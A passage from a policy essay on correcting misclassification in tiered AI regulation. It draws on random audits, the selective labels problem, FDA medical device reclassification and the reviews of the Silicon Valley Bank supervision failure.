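If a review is a tenth as burdensome as an over-classification, as assumed earlier, a hundred random checks are as burdensome as ten over-classifications. They find about two dangerous systems, so they are worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as bad as an over-classification, even before counting the value of knowing the error rate.

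The authority can find more dangerous systems with the same number of checks if it has some idea where to look. Suppose 150 of the 800 low-tier systems are there because their providers used a filter like the one in Article 6(3), and 10 of the 15 dangerous systems are among them. The authority draws 50 systems at random from this group and 50 from the other 650. On average it will find between three and four dangerous systems instead of two, and the chance of finding none falls from 13% to 1%. The authority could instead form the first group from systems with missing validation.

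The results then need weighting. Each dangerous system found in the first sample represents three in its group, and each one found in the second represents 13. If the inspectors find three in the first sample and none in the second, the estimate for the whole low tier is nine. Without the weights, three finds in 100 checks would give an estimate of 24.

Without the second sample, the authority would be assuming that it knows where the danger lies. Managers will want to drop the sample as wasteful because it will usually turn up nothing. But even if fifty checks in the larger group turn up no dangerous systems, there could still be about 36 there, so this sample may deserve more than half of the checks when the authority's main aim is to estimate its error rate.

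Systems inspected because of a complaint should never count toward the random sample. They are more likely to be dangerous than randomly selected systems, so including them inflates the estimate of how many low-tier systems are dangerous. The authority can investigate both kinds and tally them separately.

The AI Act leaves room for random checks but does not require them. Under Article 80, an authority must evaluate a system that its provider has declared not high-risk if there is "sufficient reason" to doubt the declaration, and random selection is not such a reason. The same article lets authorities perform "appropriate checks" using the EU database, which seems to allow them to select registered systems at random. Unregistered systems are harder to check because the authority has no list of them, though it could build a rough one from app stores, public procurement records and trade directories.

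Inspectors will also find fewer records in the low tier. The Act gives authorities full access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, but a low-tier provider may have kept little of either. External tests, like the paired CVs, will often be the only evidence.

A check that finds no problem covers only the version inspected. Providers update their products, so the authority should keep last year's systems in the draw, even though this means inspecting some of them twice. If products never changed, it could limit the second year's 100 checks to systems not yet inspected, which would cut the chance of finding none of the 15 to about 1%.

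## Finding harmless systems in the high tier

Random checks work in the low tier because inspectors can see how systems behave without the high-tier duties. In the high tier, those duties already restrain the systems, so harmless and dangerous ones can be hard to tell apart. In the running example, 155 of the 200 high-tier systems are harmless, but their incident records look much like those of the 45 dangerous ones.

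### The selective labels problem

The cause is the selective labels problem, in which nobody observes the outcome of the decision not taken. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in 2017 with data on bail, an example that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses. A court can find out whether a defendant would come to trial or commit another crime only by releasing that person. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that lenders have the same difficulty, because they learn whether someone repays only if they make the loan.

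An AI authority's decision can prevent any outcome, as when a company abandons a product because it cannot afford the high-tier duties, or it can change the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats these two versions of the problem separately.

Suppose the authority puts a tool that ranks job applicants in the high tier. The provider tests it for age bias, documents the results and trains recruiters to question the scores. Two years pass without a complaint. The tool may never have been biased, or the testing may have removed a bias, and the incident record is empty either way. If the provider had dropped the tool instead, the record would also be empty, and the authority would have no product to inspect.

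Waiting for systems to build up clean records does very little to show which are harmless. Suppose each of the 45 dangerous systems would have a 20% chance of a serious incident each year without the duties and a 10% chance with them. After one year, about 195 of the 200 systems would have a clean record, and 79% of those would be harmless, compared with 77.5% of the whole tier. After five years, only 85% of the systems with clean records would be harmless. If the duties prevented all harm, the share would stay at 77.5%, so the authority learns less from a clean record when the duties work better.

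Standard statistical adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*), so the authority has to get new evidence.

### Re-examining a random sample

The most direct method is to draw high-tier systems at random and classify them again. Suppose the authority re-examines 50 of the tier's 200 systems and judges 39 of them harmless. The estimate for the whole tier is then 78%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points, so between 136 and 176 systems are probably over-classified. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 115 reviews, but 50 are enough to check whether the high tier is mostly harmless.

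Reviewers have to judge what the system would do without the high-tier duties, and the provider's files can help. If testing uncovered a bias that the provider then fixed, the duties were probably justified. If three years of tests and human checks never changed the product or overturned one of its outputs, the case for the high tier is weaker. Reviewers can also test some systems with their safeguards switched off, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with the Astra models.

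The method's weakness is that it substitutes reviewers' opinions for missing outcomes. Suppose reviewers judge nine in ten harmless systems and nine in ten dangerous systems correctly. They would then estimate the harmless share at about 72% instead of 77.5%, which is a tolerable error. But if the authority re-examined all 200 systems and moved down every one the reviewers cleared, it would move down about 140 harmless systems and four or five dangerous ones. That would be worthwhile unless moving down a dangerous system is more than about 31 times as bad as leaving a harmless one in the high tier.

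Reviewers also have a reason to be too strict, because they will have to explain themselves if they clear a system that later does harm, but not if they leave a harmless one in the high tier. The authority can reduce this pressure by asking reviewers only for a probability and using the published cost ratio to set the tier.

To make expert opinion more reliable, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using it in place of the missing outcome only in cases where experts consistently agree. For an AI authority, these would be the systems that several reviewers independently call harmless. However, reviewers with the same training may share the same mistaken belief, and their agreement would then make the error harder to see.

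### Comparing decision-makers who disagree

One decision-maker may allow a case that another would block. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) presents a method that uses these differences when cases are assigned to decision-makers largely at random.

Suppose the authority randomly assigns 1,000 systems to two classifiers, 500 each. The stricter one puts 120 in the high tier and the more lenient one puts 80. If the stricter classifier would also have caught everything the lenient one did, about 40 systems in the lenient classifier's low tier would have been subject to high-tier duties under the stricter one. Their behavior can be used to estimate how similar systems in the stricter classifier's high tier would have behaved without those duties. If the lenient classifier's 500 systems do no more harm overall than the stricter classifier's 500, the duties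 were probably unnecessary for these borderline systems.

The method takes little extra work, since classifiers disagree anyway, but 40 systems are too few to draw firm conclusions from. If four of them are dangerous, they will cause about one serious incident a year, which the authority could easily attribute to chance. The authority would do better to have both classifiers judge the same files and to send those on which they disagree for a full review.

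The comparison also needs cases that could have been placed in either the high tier or a lower one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single estimate only if the recorded facts explain which cases have outcomes and every kind of case has some chance of having one. If classifiers relied on facts they didn't record, the data may support only a range of estimates. In the EU, Annex III systems that profile people always stay in the high tier, so even a lenient classifier can't place one in a lower tier for comparison.

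Countries that classify differently offer a larger natural experiment. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) reviewed studies of medical devices in the United States and the European Union. At the time, the EU approved high-risk devices on much lighter evidence. One of the studies followed 42 applications to the FDA's strict route. The US and the EU both approved 23 of the devices, and the EU was first every time, by an average of 3.5 years. The FDA refused seven, five of which had EU approval.

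Those five devices offer close to the comparison an authority needs, because European patients received them and American patients did not. If the devices did well in Europe, the FDA was probably too strict, and if they injured people, the refusals were right. But European regulators released little information. When researchers asked manufacturers for the evidence behind devices that the UK had recalled or warned about, only 2% supplied any.

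The size of the delay is also uncertain. A study of 46 high-risk devices, run by an industry institute and a consulting firm, put the average lag behind Europe at about three years, but it used a convenience sample, and Kramer and colleagues warn that its methods favor the industry's view. The lag for moderate-risk devices was only about four months, so the delay was concentrated in the top tier, where over-classification would harm patients the most.

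An AI authority could make the same comparison for a hiring tool that is subject to heavy legal duties in the EU and none in another country. It would need incident data from that country and would have to allow for differences in how employers use the tool. A company may also sell a version abroad that it built to EU requirements, so the incident data from abroad would also reflect the effect of those requirements.

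### Lifting the duties in stages

The authority can also lift some duties and monitor the results. The FDA has done this with entire types of medical devices for decades, though seldom as an experiment.

Any new medical device that is not equivalent to an existing one starts in class III, the highest risk class, whatever its actual risk. The FDA can later move it down, on its own initiative or at a manufacturer's request, if lighter rules would give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. FDA's *Hematology and Pathology Devices; Reclassification of In Situ Hybridization Test Systems* (2026) describes this process for laboratory tests that help doctors choose a cancer drug. In June 2025, the FDA proposed moving these tests to class II. Fewer than five commenters responded, all in support, and the FDA issued the final order in August 2026. The order replaced premarket approval with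 "special controls", such as requirements for labeling and precision studies. The College of American Pathologists' *FDA’s CDRH Announces Reclassification Process for Most High Risk IVD* describes a wider FDA plan to move most class III laboratory tests down, and in November 2025 the FDA proposed the same step for a group of genetic tests.

To study how safety changes when a device type moves to a lower risk class, Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types that the FDA moved down between 1980 and 2015 with similar types that it did not move at the time.

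| Move | New products and companies | Prices | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to class II | Patent filings and FDA submissions up 140% to 315%; new entrants up 600% | Little change | No significant change |
| Class II to class I | Modest rise in patents; new entrants up 72% | Procedures that use the devices 32% cheaper | Significant fall |

The finding on devices moved from class III to class II matters most here. If the strict duties had been preventing a lot of harm, serious adverse events should have risen after the FDA removed them. But the estimates are rough. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the economist Matthew Fiedler described the adverse-event results for this move in an earlier version of the paper as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy. The large percentages also start from small numbers. In that version, new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a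 base of 0.5.

The FDA also didn't choose these device types at random. After a 1990 law, it moved many class II types down using a cutoff based on past adverse events. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) calls this a crude measure, based on annual counts of deaths, hospitalizations and other serious events. These counts ignore how often a device is used, so a rarely used device looks safe. The events also happened while the class II rules were in force, so a low count could mean that the rules were working. This is the selective labels problem again, and the FDA took the risk of ignoring it.

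Moving device types to a lower risk class seems to have worked. ProMarket adds that safety improved most in the types that came closest to failing the cutoff, which suggests that the FDA could have moved more types down. Rogers chose comparison types with similar earlier scores to account for the tendency of types to improve after an unusually bad year.

An AI authority could learn more from relieving systems of high-tier duties if it chose at random which to relieve first. If it had 40 high-tier systems that reviewers considered harmless, it could relieve 20 now and 20 in two years, while keeping the duty to report incidents for all 40. Any difference in reported incidents between the two groups over those two years would then be due to the duties or to chance.

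The main difficulty is that, with so few systems, a year without incidents may be luck. If two of the 20 relieved systems were dangerous, and each had a 20% chance of causing an incident that year, there would still be a 64% chance that neither did. The authority should therefore track more frequent signs of trouble, such as upheld complaints, and lift the duties one at a time, perhaps starting with the outside audit and ending with the bias tests. This staged approach suits tools whose errors people can reverse. It is a poor way to test whether a system that controls a dam needs its safeguards, because a failure could do permanent harm.

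### Letting providers ask

Providers know their products best, and those in the high tier have a reason to contest a classification that is too strict. A petition procedure lets a provider submit evidence for a lower tier and requires the authority to respond. It costs little to run and could reveal errors that a random sample of 50 misses.

Petitions will come disproportionately from companies with money at stake. Rogers found that patent filings jumped when the FDA granted a petition, and that the long-run effect was more than twice as large as when the FDA acted on its own. Manufacturers probably petition where they expect a valuable market. A school that built its own small tool for sorting applications is unlikely to hire a lawyer to contest its tier, so the authority should not treat a lack of petitions as agreement with the tier.

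Granting one maker's request for a new risk class can help everyone who makes a similar product. In March 2023, the FDA put one maker's simple COVID-19 test in class II at the maker's request, and it later wrote the new class into its regulations for that type of test.

However, the evidence may belong to competitors. The FDA generally has to justify a reclassification with public evidence, and cannot use the safety studies in a company's approved application until six years after approval. Rogers blames reliance on manufacturers' proprietary data for the slow reclassification of soft contact lenses, which took about a decade. Because an AI system may be obsolete in six years, an authority would need the right to use providers' test results for classification decisions much sooner, while keeping trade secrets out of its published reasons.

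### Products that never reach the market

Petitions and random samples cover only products that exist. The best evidence on products that an agency delays or refuses comes from drug regulation, because every application leaves a file.

Sacks and colleagues (2014), a team of FDA researchers, examined 302 applications for new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them at the first attempt. It later approved 71 (47%) of the other 151, a median of 435 days after the first refusal.

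Those 71 are not necessarily errors. A company may have run another trial or settled on a better dose before it applied again, in which case the refusal led to better evidence or a better treatment. If the company only resubmitted the same data with a clearer analysis, patients may have waited more than a year for nothing. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know what the FDA objected to and what changed.

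When the FDA will not approve an application in its current form, it explains why in a complete response letter. Until recently it seldom published these letters unless it later approved the drug, and companies summarized them as they liked. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, describes a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA had given. When the FDA had asked for a new clinical trial, companies left that out about 40% of the time, according to the FDA.

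In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters in one database. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all of them concerned products the FDA later approved, so they can't be used to estimate how often a refusal is reversed. In September 2025, the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly.

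The FDA paused the promised releases in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug maker, and resumed them in July. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported an apparent second pause on 12 November. But two letters from that same month were on the FDA's website by 2 December, according to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*. The FDA now plans a formal rule on releasing the letters. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said that the staff time needed to black out confidential passages was a bigger obstacle to an earlier attempt than industry objections. An AI authority could avoid much of this by requiring providers to submit a public version of each petition and by writing its refusals for publication from the start.

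In one of the November letters, the FDA refused to approve ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics. Summit said that the FDA wanted proof of longer survival, which no approved treatment for these patients had shown. Because the FDA published its reasons, outsiders can now argue about whether the standard was too high. China approved the drug in 2024, so the experience of patients there may eventually help settle the argument.

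Providers that abandon an AI product have usually not filed an application for it. To find these products, the authority could start by listing those that providers sell in comparable countries but not in its own, and ask the providers why. Some will blame the high-tier duties when the real reason was weak demand, so the authority should also ask for internal cost estimates.

For products that still exist in some form, the authority can run a supervised trial, often called a regulatory sandbox, in which the provider uses the system with a limited group of real users before meeting every requirement. A hospital might use a scheduling tool for six months while inspectors compare the tool's decisions with those of the staff. The trial produces outcome data that would not otherwise exist. But only providers who expect to do well will volunteer, and they will take more care than usual while inspectors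 watch. A good result therefore justifies a cautious wider launch, but it is weak evidence about products whose providers did not volunteer.

### Tiers that nobody revisits

Some classification errors persist because the authority never makes a final decision. *Medical Devices* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, explains why the 228 class III submissions of 2003 to 2007 could go through the FDA's lighter route. The law let older types of class III device use that route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. The FDA had cleared submissions for 24 types of device without doing either.

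| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Congress creates the three classes and expects all class III devices to go through premarket approval eventually |
| 1990 | Congress orders the FDA to settle the class of the older types by December 1995 |
| 1994 | The FDA publishes a plan without completion dates |
| 2008 | 20 of the 24 types can still use the lighter route, and the FDA has moved the other four down to class II |
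| 2011 | 26 types of device remain unsettled |
| 2015 | The FDA misses its own target for finishing |
| 2019 | The FDA finishes in December |

The delay allowed both kinds of error. The four types that moved to a lower class had not needed their class III label. Four others, which accounted for 39 of the 228 clearances, were among those the FDA had described in 1994 as an unreasonably high risk to public health. By 2011, the FDA had cleared an estimated 67 more submissions for types whose classification was still unsettled. When the auditors asked for a completion date, officials gave none and said the work depended on resources and priorities. According to GAO's later follow-up, the process ended 24 years after the legal deadline.

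An expiry date is meant to keep harmless systems from staying in the high tier indefinitely. A high-tier classification would lapse after, say, five years unless the authority renewed it. With 200 high-tier systems, the authority would review about 40 a year, which is manageable and would also give it an ongoing estimate of the share that are harmless.

An expiry date on high-risk status is dangerous if the authority falls behind on its reviews. If the FDA's unsettled types had dropped to class II automatically in 1995, hip joints and implanted blood-access devices would have moved down with the rest, whether or not they were safe. But if nothing happens at expiry, the date is as ineffective as the one Congress set. A compromise is to keep the duties in force, publish a list of overdue reviews, and let the provider take the case to an outside panel. The EU could attach such a date to whole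 categories, since the Commission can remove uses from the high-risk list.

Bank supervisors have a similar backlog on a smaller scale. When Federal Reserve examiners find a weakness at a bank, they issue a formal finding that the bank must address. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (2026) looked at what happened after banks reported fixing the problem. For six findings from reviews that compared several large banks, examiners took several months after receiving the evidence to close five and about six weeks to close the sixth.

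The inspector general examined delays in closing supervisory findings, which are separate from banks' 1-to-5 ratings, although American Banker's *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* describes a delay in updating the ratings. These delays matter to banks because open findings can make it harder to open branches or merge. The inspectors chose six findings by judgment, too few to give a rate for the whole system, but several Fed employees told them that such delays were common.

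The delays had ordinary causes that would be easy to repeat. Examiners often waited for the next annual review before finishing their checks, and three groups had to coordinate before closing a finding. The record system was so poor that when a senior officer asked how long the checks took, staff had to compile the figures by hand. An AI authority should record the dates on which a provider submits evidence for a lower tier and receives an answer, and publish the median wait.

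The Fed has since moved far in the other direction. Examiners now generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm a fix, unless they have rated those auditors unsatisfactory. In early 2026, the Fed also began reviewing every open finding to decide whether to close, downgrade or eliminate it. The number of open findings had already fallen for banks of all sizes before that review, according to National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Reports Decline in Open Supervisory Findings Across All Bank Portfolios* (2025). The decline could mean that banks became safer or that the Fed raised its threshold for findings. People who had no part in closing the findings could re-examine a sample of them to help determine which explanation is right.

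### Is over-classification cheap insurance?

Many people would say that looking for harmless systems in the high tier isn't worth the trouble. Extra paperwork for a harmless product is a nuisance, they would argue, but a dangerous product without safeguards can ruin lives, so an authority that is unsure should put the product in the high tier and leave it there.

The extra cost can be large, however. Rogers cites a survey of 204 device companies in which bringing a product to market cost an average of $24 million through the lighter FDA route and $75 million through premarket approval. The companies were mostly young and reported their own costs, and Kramer and colleagues considered the industry surveys they reviewed poorly done. Even so, the rush of new companies after the FDA moved devices to a lower risk class suggests that the strict route had been keeping them out. High-tier duties for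 AI software will probably cost far less than clinical trials, but much smaller sums can price out a small provider.

Stricter review also costs the authority more. The FDA estimated that in 2005 it spent about $870,000 reviewing a submission for premarket approval, about 48 times the $18,200 it spent on one under the lighter route.

If the AI authority spends two working days a year on each of its 200 high-tier systems, 310 of those 400 days go to the 155 harmless ones. If a random check in the low tier takes three days, the authority could use the same time for about 100 checks, which would find about two of the 15 dangerous systems there each year. Keeping harmless systems in the high tier as a precaution thus leaves some dangerous ones undiscovered in the low tier, where they can harm people.

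Heavy duties can weaken a company's own caution. Rogers found that adverse events fell after devices moved from class II to class I, and attributes this partly to manufacturers losing a legal defense. In the 1990s, US manufacturers could often use FDA clearance to defend themselves against lawsuits, so those without it had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved mainly at larger companies, which could not avoid damages by going bankrupt. A later round of deregulation, after courts had narrowed the defense, produced no detectable change in safety. The effect depends on American liability law, and an AI authority should not expect it where victims rarely sue or cannot tell that software harmed them.

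The insurance argument is strongest for new kinds of system. Rogers found that moving a device type to a lower risk class could raise risk while people were still discovering how it could fail, whereas mature types moved down without any loss of safety. By that reasoning, an authority should accept considerable over-classification when a technology is new and review it as experience accumulates. This is harder to apply to AI, because an update can make much of what the authority has learned about how a product fails out of date.

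## Reviewing the oversight body after a failure

Random checks and petitions correct one system's classification at a time, and they seldom explain why the error was made. The same cause may have led the authority to misclassify many other systems. A retrospective review looks for that cause by examining how the oversight body judged and acted, either after an event or at a fixed interval. US law has required such reviews of bank supervisors since 1991.

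### Five things to settle in advance

An authority that designs its review after a scandal will have to agree the terms with people who have a stake in the answer. It is better to settle five points beforehand:

- What starts the review. A fixed rule, such as a loss above a certain sum, takes the decision away from officials who would rather not look.
- Who conducts it. Insiders know the records and can begin the next day. Outsiders have less to protect, but somebody has to choose and pay them.
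- What the reviewers may see. Case files contain the decisions. To learn the reasons, reviewers usually need drafts, emails and interviews as well.
- When the report is due. A short deadline helps to stop the error from recurring, while a long one leaves time to compare the case with others.
- Who may read it. Staff may speak more frankly to a confidential review, but nobody outside can check its conclusions.

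### The US material loss review

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pays insured depositors from a fund that banks finance. If the failure costs the fund more than a set sum, the law requires the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank to investigate within six months. An inspector general works inside the agency but reports independently of its managers. Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) lists the inspector general's three tasks: find out why the bank's problems caused the loss, review the agency's supervision, and make recommendations where appropriate.

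Congress created this review duty in 1991 and set the loss threshold at $25 million or 2% of the bank's assets, whichever was larger. After nearly 300 banks failed in 2009 and 2010, inspectors general had more reviews than they could handle, and Congress raised the threshold to $200 million for two years and $150 million for the next two. Since 2014 it has been $50 million for a bank of any size. The 1991 formula was more lenient toward large banks. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, so a loss of up to roughly $4.2 billion would not have required a review under that formula. For losses below the threshold, the inspector general still has to check whether anything unusual about the failure justifies a full review.

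The best feature of this rule is that an inquiry can begin without anyone admitting a mistake. The FDIC estimates the loss from a bank failure, and the inspector general must investigate if the loss is high enough. An AI authority has no insurance fund whose losses could trigger an inquiry. It would have to use a cruder measure, such as the number of people a system harmed, and have someone other than the staff who classified the system do the counting.

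### The British duty

The Financial Services Act 2012 requires the United Kingdom's two main financial regulators to carry out their own investigation and report to the Treasury when events caused, or could have caused, serious harm and a serious regulatory failure may have contributed. The duty covers failures in the rules as well as in how staff applied them, so a similar duty for AI oversight bodies could cover a system that an authority classified correctly under a badly drawn category.

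The weakness is that the duty arises only when it "appears" to the regulator that it may have failed, so the Treasury can also order an investigation. The Treasury did this in 2019 after the collapse of London Capital & Finance, which had sold high-risk bonds to more than 11,000 people, many of them ordinary savers. The Financial Conduct Authority, which had authorized the firm, appointed the former judge Elizabeth Gloster to investigate the authority's conduct.

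Gloster's report of December 2020 found that the regulator had taken too narrow a view of its perimeter, the boundary between activities that need its permission and those that do not. The firm was authorized, but selling its own bonds was not a regulated activity, so staff paid too little attention to the bond business even when members of the public warned them about it. An AI authority could easily make the same mistake with a company that has one product in the high-risk tier and a more dangerous one outside it.

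### Seen early, acted on late

Reviewers of failed banks have reported much the same thing for over thirty years. In 1991, the GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Bank Supervision* that regulators often did not use their strongest powers against troubled banks. Congress responded that year with a law that required regulators to step in as a bank's capital fell and also created the material loss review.

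*The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post by the blogger bankregblog, describes earlier reviews of bank supervision. After the 2008 crisis, an outside review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that supervisors were too deferential in profitable times and slow because they sought consensus. In 2011, the Fed's inspector general summarized its reviews of banks that had failed since 2009. Many examiners had identified the key risks but had not forced the banks to address them in time. They often decided to act eventually, but too late to save the bank.

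The repetition could mean that the agencies never fixed the problem, as bankregblog is inclined to think. But some of it comes from studying only failed banks, which are almost by definition banks that nobody rescued in time. Suppose examiners find serious weaknesses at 200 banks and act promptly at 180 of them and late at 20. If two of the 180 fail and ten of the 20 fail, reviewers will study 12 failures and find late action in 10 of them, or 83%, even though examiners acted promptly at 90% of the weak banks.

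The summaries are good evidence that late action is dangerous, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because reviews are required only for banks that failed. To measure how common late action is, a reviewer would also have to look at banks that recovered.

An AI authority should not take staff interviews or surveys as proof that its people speak up. For a 2015 review of its supervision of the largest banks, the Fed interviewed 122 current and former team members, and more than 95% said they felt able to raise concerns and express divergent views. In 2023, another Fed review found that some supervisors of a smaller bank had held back, though they were on different teams.

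### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. The bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales on 8 March 2023. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and California closed the bank on 10 March. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its fund at about $20 billion and later at $16.1 billion, more than 300 times the threshold for a review.

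The Federal Reserve supervised the bank through its Reserve Bank in San Francisco, jointly with the state. Besides giving an overall rating from 1 to 5, supervisors separately grade qualities such as management and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand). The inspector general's chronology and the Fed's own review show what examiners found and what they did about it.

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
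|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits concentrated in venture capital and private equity firms, and potentially volatile | Issued one formal finding and kept the liquidity grade at 1 |
| February 2021 | Weak management of technology risks | Planned an enforcement agreement and considered a downgrade, then did neither |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in the bank's planning for a cash shortage | Issued six findings; postponed new ratings by six months |
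| June 2022 | Large unrealized losses on bonds, flagged by the Fed's surveillance staff | Left the examiners' priorities unchanged |
| August 2022 | Ineffective governance and risk management | Cut the overall rating from 2 to 3, the first downgrade since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued a finding and planned a downgrade for early 2023 |
| March 2023 | A run by depositors | The bank failed before the downgrade or the new enforcement agreement was ready |

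In their study of failing banks, Correia and colleagues report that SVB was rated 2 when it collapsed. The inspector general's table lists an overall rating of 3 by then, with liquidity and market risk still rated 2. Either rating was far too favorable. According to a Fed presentation in February 2023, the bank's unrealized losses had equaled 110% of its capital the previous autumn.

Most of the delay came from difficulty changing an existing judgment. The Fed supervises banks in groups by size, and SVB moved from the regional group to the large-bank group in 2021 with a satisfactory rating. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Fed's internal review, that rating became the new team's default view. Staff who found serious liquidity problems late in 2021 wondered whether it was reasonable to change a rating only a few months old. The inspector general adds that they wanted more evidence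 before overruling their colleagues.

The good grade also made examiners less likely to find out that it was wrong. Bankregblog points out that they gave SVB's liquidity only limited reviews partly because they had rated it "strong". A low-tier AI system has the same problem, because its tier is the reason nobody inspects it.

The Fed's supervision of SVB was made worse by BETR, a statistical model that recommended how many hours examiners should spend on each bank. For SVB, it recommended 50 hours on liquidity out of a total of 4,870 in 2019, and 50 out of 3,920 in 2020. A Fed official told the inspector general that the Fed had built the model for banks with under $10 billion in assets and had never tested it on banks of SVB's size, because there were too few of them. Examiners did spend more time than the model recommended, but some felt bound by it, and one interviewee called the recommended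 hours "a detrimental handcuff". An AI authority that uses a scoring tool to allocate its inspections should ask which kinds of AI system the designers tested it on.

### Four inquiries into one failure

By December 2026, the Fed, its inspector general, the GAO and an outside consulting firm, Starling, had all investigated the supervision of SVB.

The Fed's staff finished first, working from 13 March to 28 April 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says they had not supervised the bank, had full access to the record and internal messages, and could interview colleagues. They warned that they wrote with hindsight and that a longer inquiry might reach other conclusions. The Fed published their report and many supervisory documents that it normally keeps secret, but not the interview transcripts.

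The GAO published a preliminary review on the same day. It faulted SVB's risky strategy and weak risk management, and found that supervisors had spotted the problems but not escalated their response in time. In a fuller report in March 2024, the GAO recommended clearer rules for when the Fed must escalate.

The inspector general's review, finished on 25 September 2023, covered January 2018 to the collapse. Its staff could read notes of the internal meetings at which examiners had argued over ratings, and they identified several points at which a downgrade was due. The Fed agreed with all seven of their recommendations.

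Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, then commissioned a new inquiry from Starling. She announced the first results on 18 September 2026 (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). This first stage assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). For the second report, published on 30 November, Starling interviewed current and former Fed officials, according to a Chinese news brief, CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026). Starling plans four reports, with the last due in early 2027, according to the brief.

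| Inquiry | Time after the failure | What it blamed on the supervisory side |
|---|---|---|
| Fed staff | 7 weeks | Underestimated risks, slow action, and weaker rules and a less assertive approach after 2018 |
| GAO, preliminary | 7 weeks | Failure to escalate in time |
| Inspector general | 6½ months | Supervision that did not grow with the bank, a poor handover between teams, and too little scrutiny of interest-rate risk |
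| Starling, initial findings | 3½ years | Risk aversion and unclear authority |
| Starling, second report | 3 years and 8 months | Authority split between the Fed's Board in Washington and the Reserve Banks |

Accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's failure agree that supervisors knew of serious weaknesses and did not get them fixed, but differ on when they knew. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) quotes Bowman's summary that staff "knew, or should have known" by March 2022. *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026), published a month later, gives a date at least nine months before the collapse, or about June 2022, when the surveillance staff raised the alarm. A reviewer has to decide whether an authority "knows" something once one office has written it down or only once the people in charge of the file have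 read it.

### Where they conflict

The main dispute is about a 2018 law in which Congress raised the size at which tougher standards applied automatically to banks. The Fed then wrote its own "tailoring" rules to match. The Fed's internal reviewers said these changes weakened the rules for SVB and delayed closer supervision by at least three years. They calculated that under the old rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to act differently.

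According to Bowman, however, Starling found that the law did not cause the delays in supervisory action. Starling also cleared Randal Quarles, the vice chair who oversaw the tailoring, because he had left that post in October 2021, before the bank's weaknesses were most apparent.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Starling's finding concerns why supervisors were slow in 2022, while much of the internal review's case concerns which rules applied and which team was in charge before then. A bank subject to stricter rules from 2018 might have held more cash even if its examiners were slow. The inspector general's evidence also supports part of the internal review, since officials said the Fed had told teams to supervise a bank with $95 billion in assets much as they would one with $10 billion.

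It is harder to determine whether pressure from above made examiners timid. Fed staff told the internal reviewers that they had felt a shift in culture toward reducing burdens on banks, though no written policy required it. Their main example was an agreement on technology risks that, according to the internal review, examiners dropped in 2021 because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. The inspector general describes a more routine decision. An agreement with a bank of that size needed a legal review in Washington, officials debated whether a technology examination justified a downgrade, and after talking to the state regulator they chose to monitor the bank instead.

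Both accounts could be true. This episode happened while Quarles was still in office, so the date of Quarles's departure does not settle the question. Bankregblog complains that the explanation is hard to test because it is not easy to tell an examiner who felt inhibited from one who made a mistake. If the examiners had written down in 2021 why they dropped the agreement, reviewers would not have had to reconstruct their reasons from memory two years later. A prediction record with a field for reasons would help an AI authority in the same way.

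Others think both sides have the wrong diagnosis. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that supervisors had been assertive enough, but about compliance processes rather than the risks that caused the bank to fail. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, which fits that view. Starling's second report also fits it, since Starling found substantial supervisory action that failed to resolve the bank's weaknesses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). An authority that judged its inspectors by the number of findings they issue would have rated the SVB team highly.

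Two competent reviews of the same files can support opposite reforms. On the law firm Davis Polk's (2023) reading of the inspector general's report, excessive concern for due process was not among the causes. The firm argued that weakening banks' procedural protections because of the internal review would therefore be a mistake.

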